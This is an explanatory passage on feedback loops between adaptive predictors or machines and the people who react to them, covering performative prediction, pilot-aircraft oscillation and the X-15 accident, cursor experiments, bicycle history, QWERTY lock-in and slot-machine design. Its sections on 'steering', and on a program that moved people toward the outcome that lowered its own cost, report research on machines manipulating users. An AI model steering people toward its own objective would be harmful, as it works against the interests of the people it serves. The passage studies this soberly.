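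In their notation, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce while model θ is in use. A single case, such as one borrower and what happened to the loan, is z, and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, a penalty for the model's error on that case. *Retraining* means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

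θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ*)

A library might forecast attendance at its evening events and hire performers in proportion to the forecast. Ten people come regardless of the performers, who attract *e* more for each person forecast, so a forecast of θ leads to an attendance of 10 + *e*θ on average. The librarian scores forecasts by their squared error, so the best new forecast is the average of the latest attendances.

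If the librarian starts with a forecast of 0 and *e* is 0.5, ten people come on average, and the next forecast is 10. Average attendance then rises to 15, then to 17.5, and eventually settles at 20. The final forecast is accurate, but it is a poor measure of how much the town originally wanted evening events, because the library's response to its forecasts attracted half of the audience.

With *e* = 1.2, the forecasts go 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing without limit, although in practice the library's seating would limit attendance. The equation still has a fixed point, at 10 / (1 − 1.2) = −50, but attendance can't be negative, and each round of retraining moves the forecast further from that point. If people dislike crowds, *e* can be negative. With *e* = −0.5, the forecasts go 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle at 6⅔.

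Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by *e*, which is the gain around this loop. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of the result. Retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ρ = εβ/γ < 1

The three symbols on the left of the inequality measure different responses:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the average distance one would have to move the data to turn one into the other.
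- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. It is the least amount of curvature the loss has as the parameters vary, so a large γ means that moving away from the best model soon becomes costly.

In effect, ε limits how strongly people respond to the model, and β/γ limits how strongly the retrained model responds to people. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most ρ. For squared error in the library example, β and γ are both 2, so β/γ is 1 and ρ is the size of *e*.

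Retraining may never settle, even when people react only weakly to the model, if a small change in the data can change the model a lot. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the parameter must lie between −1 and 1 and the loss is a straight line, so the best value is at one end of the range. However slightly people respond, retraining from any point except 0 makes the parameter jump between −1 and 1 forever.

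The theorem also assumes that people have no memory, so a model produces the same data whenever someone uses it, regardless of which models came before. This assumption fits a library audience that decides afresh each week better than it fits a person whose tastes have shifted over several years of using a feed.

A stable model can still be worse than an alternative. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. In one version of their example, the coin starts with a 70 percent chance of heads, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50 adds a tenth of a point to that chance. The stable prediction is about 72.2 percent, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. But a prediction of 75 percent has a slightly lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5 percent of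 the time. The higher prediction moves the coin further from even odds, which makes each toss easier to predict.

A model that minimises average loss after people have reacted to it is *performatively optimal*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the ways of reducing this loss into learning and steering. Learning fits the model better to people as they are, while steering changes people so that they are easier to predict or the loss falls for some other reason. Retraining treats the latest data as fixed at each step, so it does not optimise for steering, although its predictions may still change people. The stable model is easier to recognise than the optimal one. An analyst can test for stability by fitting a new model to current data and checking whether it improves on the old one. Testing for optimality requires knowing how people would behave under a different model, and current data usually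 contain little information about that.

### When no single model settles

Suppose a navigation service predicts whether a bridge will jam, using a number between 0 and 1. A prediction of ½ or more sends drivers elsewhere and the bridge stays clear, while a lower prediction brings enough drivers to jam it. If the service starts by predicting 0, the bridge jams. The service retrains and predicts 1, the bridge stays clear, and the next retraining returns the prediction to 0. This cycle repeats without end. Perdomo and colleagues use this pattern to show that a stable model need not exist. Because the drivers' reaction changes abruptly at ½, no prediction matches the outcome it produces.

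Jumps like this can easily arise when people act on a cutoff. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed level. Two students with almost the same prediction can then get very different treatment.

Perdomo proved that predictions can still be accurate in the sense of being calibrated, which means, for example, that events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. The proof assumes that outcomes fall within a known range, and that predictions affect outcomes but not the information used to make them. A prediction of heart disease may change a patient's future health, but not whether she smoked last year.

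One of the methods Perdomo describes keeps a record of past errors, giving more weight to cases that resemble the current one. Before each new prediction, it looks for a value at which the weighted errors cancel out. If their sum is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and the weights vary continuously, the sum must be zero somewhere in between. Simon used the same crossing argument, but here the continuity comes from the forecaster's own records, so people's reactions can change abruptly. At the end, the forecaster keeps all the prediction rules it has used and picks one at random for each new case. After *n* observations, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*.

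However, calibration can be a poor goal. Perdomo gives an example in which an event becomes one percentage point more likely than predicted if the prediction is 50 percent or less, and one point less likely if the prediction is higher, so no single prediction matches the resulting probability. Choosing at random between 50 percent and a number slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but the event then happens about half the time, and the predictions don't help anyone tell when it will. The squared error is about 0.25, nearly the highest possible in this example. Predicting 0 would make the event happen only 1 percent of the time and reduce the error to 0.01.

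Predicting 1 would also reduce the error to 0.01, by making the event happen 99 percent of the time. If the event is a student dropping out of school, the two predictions have opposite consequences for the student but the same squared error. Someone has to decide which outcome is better on grounds other than accuracy.

Even when a stable model exists, it can be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that finding one is *PPAD-complete* once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. A typical one resembles a huge network of rooms joined by one-way corridors, in which every room has at most one way in and one way out. Someone who starts at one end of a path can always reach another end by walking, but the number of rooms may grow exponentially with the size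 of the problem's description.

A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Another PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Researchers have found no fast method for these problems and doubt that one exists.

The library has no such difficulty, because its model has a single parameter and one line of algebra gives the fixed point. Finding a stable model becomes hard when there are many parameters that must stay within certain limits, even if the loss is squared error and people's reactions are linear. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that any method may need an exponential number of rounds of fitting models to the data those models produce. These results concern the worst cases, so they don't show that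 a typical company's model will be hard to stabilise. They are about how much calculation is needed, which was also Lewis and Richardson's point about Scriven's walker. They don't make a stable model impossible to compute, as the halting problem does for a perfect tester.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by letting the forecaster keep a collection of models and choose one at random each time. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the data the mixture produced.

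To find one, they use methods with low *regret*. Regret is the difference between the total loss a learner has suffered over T rounds and the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ)

For some common methods, regret grows so slowly that the average per round shrinks toward zero, even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the data that will test it. People who react to a model can't raise regret more than such an opponent could, so the guarantee covers them too, whether or not their reactions are continuous. If the forecaster mixes all T models equally, the mixture is stable to within Regret(T)/T.

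In the bridge example, one such method is to retrain on all past days instead of only the latest one, so that each new prediction is the fraction of past days with a jam. If the service starts at 0, its predictions go 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and approach ½. Jams still happen on about half of the days, but the predictions no longer swing between 0 and 1. They aren't useful, though, because a driver who sees a prediction near ½ learns almost nothing about that day's traffic. The mixture of predictions is stable only in the sense that no fixed prediction would have scored much better on the same days. A rule that used the alternating pattern might still forecast better.

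None of these equations requires the predictor to be AI. The symbol θ can stand for a neural network or for one number in a librarian's notebook, and D(θ) applies whether people are reacting to a program, a printed table or a rumour. The librarian can carry out the retraining rule by averaging last week's attendances with a pencil. Traders could move a market by using an options-pricing formula worked out by hand, and a police force could act on crime forecasts marked on a paper map. AI and paper systems can both have ρ above or below 1, whether or not that threshold marks a difference in kind between loops.

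Computing increases the number of predictions that can be made. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the older economic theory dealt with one central forecast for a whole economy, while machine learning makes a separate prediction for each person. An office of clerks could in principle do the same for a million library members, but most of the events would be over before they finished.

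## People adapting to machines that also adapt

In the library example, the townspeople react to a given forecast the same way every week, but real users change how they respond to a machine as they get used to it. Engineers have measured this change most precisely in pilots, who constantly correct an aircraft's movements and watch the results.

In 1901, two years before his first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told a meeting of engineers that people already knew how to build wings and engines, but that nobody had worked out how to balance and steer an aircraft. McRuer and Krendel (1974) quote the speech in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* and add that for decades afterwards designers matched aircraft to pilots largely by trial and error.

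### The crossover model

Engineers could write equations for an aircraft long before they could write them for a pilot. *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (McRuer, Graham and colleagues, 1965) called the human pilot "enormously adaptive", which is why no single equation can describe how a pilot flies. Someone who flies a light trainer and then a heavy transport moves the controls differently in each. McRuer and his colleagues found that the pilot and aircraft together were much easier to describe than the pilot alone.

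In the basic experiment, a person uses a stick to keep a moving marker on a fixed line. The equipment pushes the marker around with a sum of several sine waves, so that its movement looks random and is hard to anticipate. The experimenters then change what the stick does, and the person adapts:

| What the stick sets | What the person learns to do |
|---|---|
| The marker's position | Keep moving the stick for as long as there is an error, faster for a larger one |
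| The marker's speed | Move the stick in proportion to the error |
| The marker's acceleration | Respond to how fast the error is changing, and start braking before the marker reaches the line |

The person behaves differently in each case, but the combined result is nearly the same. The marker heads back to the line at a speed proportional to the error a moment earlier:

speed of correction at time *t* = ω × (error at time *t* − τ)

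Here τ is the delay, which includes the person's reaction time. The symbol ω is the *crossover frequency*, measured in radians per second, where 2π radians make a full cycle. It sets how hard the pair corrects. If the marker drifts slowly compared with ω, the corrections mostly keep up, but they do little about a faster wobble. Engineers write the same model as

Yₚ(s) · Y꜀(s) ≈ ω e^(−τs) / s

where Yₚ stands for the pilot, Y꜀ for the aircraft, and dividing by *s* means adding up over time. The approximation holds only for frequencies near ω.

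The sine waves also let experimenters measure the pilot's response. They know which frequencies they put in, so they can look for each one in the recordings of the error and the stick. At each frequency, the size of the stick movement divided by the size of the error gives the pilot's gain, and the shift in timing between the two gives the lag. Some of the stick movement has no steady relation to the disturbance, and engineers call this part the *remnant*.

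McRuer and his colleagues tested many kinds of simulated vehicle, including one that would move further and further from the line unless someone kept correcting it. But the model describes people who can see only the error. If they can also see where the target is going, they can begin to move before an error appears, and if the target repeats a pattern, they can learn it. McRuer and Krendel treat these as stages in how a pilot organises what they perceive. In the last stage, the pilot performs a practised movement from memory, so the loop is open for a second or two while the pilot acts without responding to feedback.

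### Oscillation without a faulty part

Delay limits how hard the pair can correct. Suppose the marker is swinging from side to side at the crossover frequency, where a swing comes back around the loop at the same size. A correction that lags half a cycle, or 180 degrees, pushes the marker further in the direction it has already gone. Turning a speed into a position accounts for 90 degrees of lag, and the delay adds ωτ radians. The *phase margin* is what remains before the total reaches 180:

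phase margin = 90° − ωτ × 180°/π

At 3 radians per second, the margin falls from about 38 degrees to 4 as the delay rises from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. It reaches zero at about 0.52 seconds, so with a delay of 0.55 seconds the marker swings back and forth about every two seconds, a little further each time.

The pilot might account for 0.3 seconds of that delay and the aircraft's electronics for the other 0.25. The same pilot would have no trouble with an aircraft that responded faster, and the electronics carry out every command as designed, so the fault is in the combination of the two. The pilot can fix it by correcting more gently, since at 2 radians per second a delay of 0.55 seconds leaves a margin of 27 degrees. But gentle corrections counter a gust slowly, and a pilot close to the runway has good reason to correct harder.

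In a *pilot-induced oscillation*, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplify each other, although the name mentions only the pilot. In October 1977, NASA's prototype space shuttle *Enterprise* began to oscillate while landing from its last glide test. It bounced off the runway and settled after the pilot eased off the controls. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a similar danger for a rocket plane returning from the edge of space. As the air thickened, any leftover oscillation sped up, so a pilot who tried to damp it by hand could easily make it worse with a badly timed movement.

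### The X-15 accident

The X-15 flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could then climb to where there is almost no air for its tail surfaces to push against. A control gain suitable for thin air could make the aircraft violently unstable in thick air. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot chose the gain. The third, which reached 354,200 feet on its highest flight, had an adaptive control system, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gain during flight.

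When the pilot moved the stick, the MH-96 calculated how fast a well-behaved aircraft would turn and moved the tail surfaces until the real aircraft turned at that rate. It raised its gain until the surfaces began to tremble, a sign that the loop was close to instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the trembling small. It could do this without measuring the air or having an accurate model of the aircraft.

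The control system's designers wanted it to adapt to the air, but it also adapted to the pilot. A sharp movement of the stick could lower the gain, because the circuit that detected trembling also picked up the pilot's commands. At high altitude, the gain could drop far enough to switch off the small rockets that steered the aircraft there, until the gain rose again. The engineers reduced this effect with a filter that weakened slow, large signals.

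The pilots had to adapt too. In an ordinary aircraft, the nose tends to drop as the speed falls, and the pilot pulls back harder on the stick to hold it up. The MH-96 held the nose where it was, so this cue disappeared. X-15 pilots began setting the controls to pitch the nose down before levelling out to land, so that they would have to pull back on the stick as usual. NASA attributed most of the strange handling to the way the system processed stick movements, and a system with fixed gain could have processed them the same way.

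The pilots generally liked the MH-96, especially in thin air, where it damped oscillations earlier than the other X-15s' systems did. But the tail surfaces could move at only about 26 degrees per second, and the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. If the gain was too high, even a modest pitch command could use up all of that speed and leave none for roll. This made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights. The circuit that set the gain added to the problem. It was supposed to lower the gain when it detected trembling, but large signals from the pilot could mask the trembling.

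Major Michael Adams took the aircraft up for its 65th flight on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical systems for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the computer and instruments, and later the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. Meanwhile, the aircraft was slowly turning sideways. Ground control kept telling him he looked good. He switched to direct control of the steering rockets, did not correct the sideways drift, and about a minute later reported that he was in a spin.

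After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, moving the tail surfaces back and forth between their limits as fast as they could go. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues traced the start of the accident to the arcing motor, not the adaptive system, and behind that to managers who had not required experimental equipment to be tested under flight conditions. The more immediate cause, they found, was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control warned Adams about his controls and instruments. Contributing factors included the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain and a design that let its failures interfere with the pilot's control. However, they concluded that the MH-96's oscillation produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams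 would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the system when he took direct control, as he was supposed to.

The original Air Force and NASA investigation board judged that Adams had mistaken one indicator for another, possibly because of vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the climb or the experiments, but thought he had probably misread an instrument that worked in two modes. The instrument did not show which mode it was in (NASA, 2015). If he did misread it, Adams was making sensible corrections for the wrong quantity. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also emphasises how the electrical and instrument failures affected his decisions.

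The X-15 accident alone cannot show that adaptive controls are more dangerous than fixed ones. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. NASA later designed an adaptive system for its Space Launch System rocket, adding it to a fixed-gain controller, and flew more than 100 test trajectories with it on an F/A-18 jet in 2013. The accident is better evidence that a dangerous loop can form with a simple adaptive system. The X-15's MH-96 dated from around 1960, had no model of the pilot, and followed one rule for turning a gain up and down.

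### Programs that changed where people settled

Adams and the MH-96 had no conflict of goals, since both were supposed to keep the aircraft under control. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested what happens when the goals differ. They recruited 60 people online, 20 for each of three experiments. Each person moved a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, *h*, and on a number *m* that a program controlled and the person could not see. The program had a different score to minimise:

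program's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The edges of the browser window were at −1 and 1. The program does best at *m* = *h* for any fixed *h*, and the person does best at *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15 for any fixed *m*.

In the first experiment, the program repeatedly moved *m* some fraction α of the way toward *h*:

new m = m + α(h − m)

The researchers tried seven values of α, from 0 to 1, in random order. Each person had two 40-second trials at each speed. In some trials the program swapped left and right, so people could not simply remember where the best spot was.

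With α = 0, *m* stayed at −0.2 and people also settled near −0.2. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by moving alone. It is a weak test of the theory, because the researchers had set *m* to its equilibrium value and only the person had to find theirs. With α = 1, the program copied the cursor immediately, and people settled near 0.2, the game's *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one side leads by choosing the best position given how the other will follow. The person led here, because moving the cursor right made *m* move right.

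Changing the speed alone therefore changed where people ended up. If people had treated *m* as fixed and moved the cursor a little whenever that shortened the bar, as the program did with its own cost, the speed would not have affected where they settled. They had in effect learned to use the program's response, though nobody had told them about it.

The second program estimated how strongly each person reacted to it. It set *m* by a rule based on *h*, shifted that rule by a constant in every second trial, and compared how far *h* and *m* had moved. It then adopted the rule that would work best against someone who reacted that strongly. After ten rounds, the rules had moved toward a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, where each side's expectation of how the other will respond is correct and each side's rule is the best one given that expectation. The cursor positions shifted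 in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. The change helped the people and hurt the program, so a better estimate of the person did not give the program more power over the outcome.

The third program adjusted its rule without estimating people's reactions. It used *m* = *Lh* for one trial and a slightly different *L* for the next, compared its own cost in the two trials, and moved *L* in the direction that lowered the cost. After ten rounds people were settling close to 0, where the program's cost was lowest. This is a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one side chooses a rule for responding that makes the other side's best choice the one the first side prefers.

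The rule that achieves this has *L* = 5/11. If someone at 0 moves the cursor slightly to the right, that movement alone lengthens the bar at a rate of 2/15. But *m* also moves to the right, by 5/11 as much, which shortens the bar at a rate of 22/75 × 5/11, or 2/15. The two effects cancel at 0, and the bar gets longer further away in either direction, so the person has no reason to leave.

The published formulas give each side's cost at the four equilibria:

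| Equilibrium | Cursor *h* | Program's *m* | Person's cost | Program's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, program leads | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The third program started from the rule *m* = *h*, so people's costs rose from about 0.080 to 0.096 as it improved its own score, though people were still better off than at the Nash equilibrium. Each person did roughly the best they could under whatever rule the program was using, so someone watching only the person would have seen sensible choices throughout.

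Chasnov and colleagues describe the third program as "effectively controlling the human's actions". That is fair even in the strict sense of control, at least within the game, because the program kept changing its rule as long as the cursor was away from the program's target. Steering people in this way does not require AI, or even a model of the person. A clerk with a notebook could have compared the two costs and adjusted *L* between trials, and a mechanical linkage could have made *m* copy *h*.

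The game made steering unusually easy. Participants had only one number to choose, the bar gave immediate feedback, and the researchers assigned the goal. Participants played for 10 to 14 minutes for a flat payment of $2 and had no other bar to switch to. People using a feed often have several goals and no display of how well they are meeting them. An experiment with an assigned goal also cannot show whether a machine would change what people want, which matters more for learning systems that steer choices over months.

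### Interfaces that learn along with their users

A prosthetic hand controlled by muscle signals is a more practical case of two learners in one loop. The user learns which muscles to tense, while software called a decoder learns which movement each pattern of signals stands for. Brain-computer interfaces work similarly. Here the user and the decoder adapt toward the same goal, but they can still interfere with each other.

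Suppose someone practises moving a cursor with such a device and lands 8 centimetres to the right of the target. Overnight, the decoder shifts its output 8 centimetres to the left. The next day the user, remembering the miss, also aims 8 centimetres to the left. The cursor lands 8 centimetres to the left of the target, although either correction alone would have fixed the error. If both keep correcting the whole error, the cursor will keep alternating between 8 centimetres too far right and 8 centimetres too far left.

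If the user corrects a fraction *a* of the error and the decoder corrects a fraction *b* at the same time, the next error is (1 − *a* − *b*) times the last. The errors die away only if *a* + *b* is between 0 and 2, the same limit as for the gain of the hourly thermostat. If the two instead take turns, each correcting the error that remains, the error after both have acted is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) times what it was, so even two full corrections leave no error. A designer can therefore make the pair more stable by slowing the decoder down or by holding it fixed while the user practises, but the user then has to put up with a poorly fitted decoder for longer.

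The designer also has to choose what the device optimises. Chasnov and colleagues point to exoskeletons, powered frames that help people walk, which adjust themselves to reduce the energy the wearer uses. Energy use is measurable and most wearers would like to reduce it, but someone recovering from a stroke may need to work a weak leg harder. A device that minimised their effort could lead them to rely on it.

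## Feedback through designers, markets and institutions

A decoder that learns can adapt to its user overnight, but a bicycle doesn't change when its rider falls off. If manufacturers hear about the falls, they can build the next model with smaller wheels. This feedback loop runs through the manufacturers and takes years.

### How the bicycle settled

The standard bicycle of the 1870s, the Ordinary (later nicknamed the penny-farthing), had pedals attached directly to a huge front wheel. A larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn of the pedals, but it also put the rider so high and far forward that a sudden stop could throw them over the handlebars. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) used the bicycle's history to introduce an approach called the social construction of technology. They explained the bicycle's design by asking which groups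 of people cared about it, what each group saw as a problem, and which solutions the group accepted.

The Ordinary's main riders were young men "of means and nerve", who used it for sport and wanted speed. Their demand favoured the high wheel. Other people wanted a safer machine, which favoured lower wheels. Convention barred women from the Ordinary, so they were left with tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told one young woman that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Some people opposed cycling altogether and pushed sticks into the wheels of passing riders.

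Makers tried several solutions to the safety problem at once. The Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879 were modified high-wheelers. Lawson's Bicyclette had a lower front wheel and a chain to the rear wheel, much like a modern bicycle, but it sold badly. Nobody at the time could have known which design would become standard. Pinch and Bijker therefore treat the invention of the "safety bicycle" as a process that lasted from 1879 to 1898. By then, people took for granted that a bicycle had low wheels, a rear chain, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

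The air tyre won acceptance because it made bicycles faster, although Dunlop had offered it as a cure for vibration. Vibration bothered people on low-wheeled bicycles, but sporting cyclists didn't see it as a problem and wanted speed. Most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and the public laughed at its sausage shape. Then racers fitted it to low-wheeled bicycles and beat everyone else. Organisers began giving high-wheelers a head start, and before long no serious racer would compete without air tyres.

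Riders' reactions clearly changed what bicycle makers built, and the new machines changed who rode and how they raced. Makers also acted on forecasts. They had begun to anticipate a market among women, and in 1890 a visitor to a cycle exhibition noticed how many safety bicycles were made for them. There is much less evidence that users controlled the design. Sporting cyclists got the speed they wanted, but from a kind of machine they had at first rejected, and no group of users kept the design near a form it had chosen.

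### Scripts and door closers

Designers have to guess how people will behave before anyone has used the product. In *The De-Scription of Technical Objects*, the sociologist Madeleine Akrich argues that designers imagine users with particular skills, tastes and motives, and build that picture into the object. She calls the result a *script*.

One of her examples is a solar lighting kit that French engineers designed for places without mains electricity. They expected users to damage it, so they gave it non-standard plugs and a control box that cut off the current when the battery ran low. Users disliked losing their lights in the evening and complained to a local electrician, who eventually wired a bypass around the box. The script had failed to predict what users would do, but such a failure completes a feedback loop only if someone who can change the design learns of it.

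Bruno Latour, who worked with Akrich, argued that objects act on people much as other people do. People often leave doors open, so the owner of a building might hire a porter to close them. A spring can do the same job more cheaply. If the spring is strong, the door slams, and people learn to get through quickly. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but a small child or someone carrying boxes may not be able to push the door open. Latour concluded that sociologists who study the porter should also study the spring, and should not assume that only the porter acts.

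The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected in 1992 that this equal treatment gave up sociology's strength in explaining what people mean by what they do. They thought an engineer could explain the mechanics of a door closer at least as well as a sociologist.

Both sides can agree that the door closer influences people. Under Ashby's test, changing the spring and watching people walk through is enough to establish this, whether or not the spring has intentions. The closer also controls the door's position in the strict sense, since it returns the door to its frame after every push, but it does nothing to restore anyone's walking speed. If the owner chose a strong spring to hurry people along, then the owner, not the closer, has a goal for their behaviour, and will control that behaviour only by checking how fast they walk and adjusting the spring.

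### Momentum and early luck

Users had more effect on the bicycle in 1880 than in 1900. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, saw this as a general pattern and called it *technological momentum*. Society can shape a young system fairly easily. As the system grows, it acquires factories, trained staff, investors and regulations that depend on its survival, and it begins to shape society more than society shapes it.

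Hughes's early example was the German chemical industry. During the First World War, BASF built large plants to make ammonia at high pressure. After the war, its engineers and equipment suited few other purposes, so it looked for new products that needed high pressure. It made methanol, and then petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete, and in 1933 the combine that had absorbed BASF signed an agreement in which Hitler's government guaranteed a price for it. The company's earlier investments had made the agreement more attractive, though Hughes did not think the technology had made it inevitable.

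The economist W. Brian Arthur's 1989 model shows how a market can become committed in this way. Two technologies compete, and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose half of all buyers think technology A is worth 5 points more than B, and the other half think the reverse. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 point to its value, and buyers arrive in random order. While neither technology leads by more than 5 buyers, everyone chooses their favourite, so the lead goes up or down by one at random. Once the lead reaches 6, every later buyer chooses the leader, even those who prefer the other technology. With these numbers this takes 36 buyers on average, and which technology wins depends on who happens to arrive early.

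An older model, Pólya's urn, shows the effect of early chance more simply. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. The chances after two draws are:

- three red and one blue: ½ × ⅔ = ⅓
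- two of each: ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅓ = ⅓
- one red and three blue: ½ × ⅔ = ⅓

After *n* draws there are *n* + 1 possible mixtures, and they are all equally likely. The final share of red can therefore be anything from 0 to 100 percent, yet in each run it settles down. If the urn holds N balls and the share of red is *x*, then

- a red draw, with chance *x*, raises the share by (1 − *x*)/(N + 1)
- a blue draw, with chance 1 − *x*, lowers it by *x*/(N + 1)

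These changes cancel out on average, so the share has no tendency to return to a half. They also shrink as the number of balls, N, grows. The first draw moves the share by 17 percentage points, but once the urn holds 1,000 balls, each draw moves it by less than a tenth of a point. If the first draw is red, red has a 75 percent chance of ending up in the majority. If eight of the first ten draws are red, the chance is about 97 percent.

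The urn has feedback without control. If someone adds 200 blue balls, the share of red falls and, on average, stays at its new level.

Arthur and two mathematicians, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, studied urns with other rules, some of which push one colour toward a monopoly. Suppose each new buyer asks three random earlier buyers what they chose and copies the majority. If 60 percent chose red, the chance that at least two of the three did is

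0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The share of red therefore tends to rise, and one colour eventually takes almost the whole market. The market recovers from small disturbances. If something cuts red's share from 95 percent to 90, about 97 percent of the next buyers choose red and its share climbs again. Nobody is trying to keep the share at any value, and there is no setting that would move it to a different one, so this recovery only looks like control. If a disturbance takes red below half, the market moves toward blue instead.

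### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1985. Its inventors arranged the letters in the early 1870s, partly to stop the typebars of a mechanical typewriter from jamming. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices used it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. It remained standard even after typewriters stopped jamming in that way. David argued that it had become standard despite a better alternative, which August Dvorak patented in 1936. He cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

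Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) reexamined the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard and found it poor. The Navy's report did not compare similar groups of typists, and Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard, was the Navy's expert on such studies at the time. In a better-controlled government study from 1956, typists needed about a month of retraining on Dvorak's layout to recover their old speed. They then improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that if a better layout repaid its cost in ten days, employers would have had good reason to switch.

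Their criticism seriously weakens QWERTY as an example of a harmful mistake. It does less to weaken the claim that the loop made the layout hard to leave, since a month of retraining is a real burden. Lock-in requires only that leaving is hard, not that something better is available, and the alternatives to QWERTY were probably not much better.

Again, the technology and its users influenced each other, but there is little sign that anyone controlled the outcome. A typist in 1920 could not change the keyboard layout, and neither could most manufacturers.

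### Slot machines in Las Vegas

Casinos had clearer goals and kept much better records. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll did the research for *Addiction by Design* (2012) in Las Vegas between 1992 and 2007, including a continuous stay of eighteen months. She interviewed the people who designed, sold and managed the gambling machines, and gamblers, many of whom she met at Gamblers Anonymous and at a clinic where she was an intern.

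Casinos once relied on trial and error, surveys, and observers who took notes to learn about their customers. From the mid-1980s they offered loyalty cards that gave players points for gambling. In *The Touch-point Collective*, Schüll (2012) reports that nearly 70 percent of American casino customers used these cards, which record the size of each bet, wins and losses, how fast the player presses the buttons, and what they eat and drink. The casino company Harrah's sorted its customers into 90 groups and marketed to each differently. According to The Wall Street Journal (2000), its computers produced "behavior modification reports", which suggested, for example, that one woman would respond best to cash and another to a free hotel room.

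Slot machines changed too. Players once put in coins, pulled a lever and bet on a single line of symbols. Later they inserted banknotes or cards, pressed a button, and could bet on many lines at once. A game could take as little as three or four seconds. Someone who stakes 20 credits across 20 lines and wins back 5 has lost money, but may still hear the sounds of a win. Schüll's *Digital Gambling* (2005) links such features to how absorbed players become and how quickly they spend. Designers talked openly about increasing "time on device", and many players also wanted to spend longer at the machines.

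One of them was Mollie, a hotel reservations clerk who began on a handheld video poker game and ended up spending whole paychecks in two-day sessions. At first she enjoyed winning. Later she put her winnings straight back into the machine, because she was playing only to stay in a trance-like state she called the machine zone. Schüll heard very similar descriptions from a waitress who played for nickels and a businessman who played for dollars.

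There is some evidence of a wider change. The share of Las Vegas residents who named machines as their favourite form of gambling rose from 30 percent in 1984 to 78 percent in 1994. But the city's population more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2008, so many people in the second survey had probably not lived there in 1984. Machines had also spread to supermarkets and petrol stations. The figures don't show how many people changed their preferences because of the machines and how many already liked them when they arrived. Studies of individual histories are better evidence. One found that regular players of video gambling machines became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers, even if they had previously gambled in other ways without trouble. Schüll's interviews describe how this felt, but she met many of her interviewees through groups for people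 with gambling problems, so the interviews don't show how often it happens.

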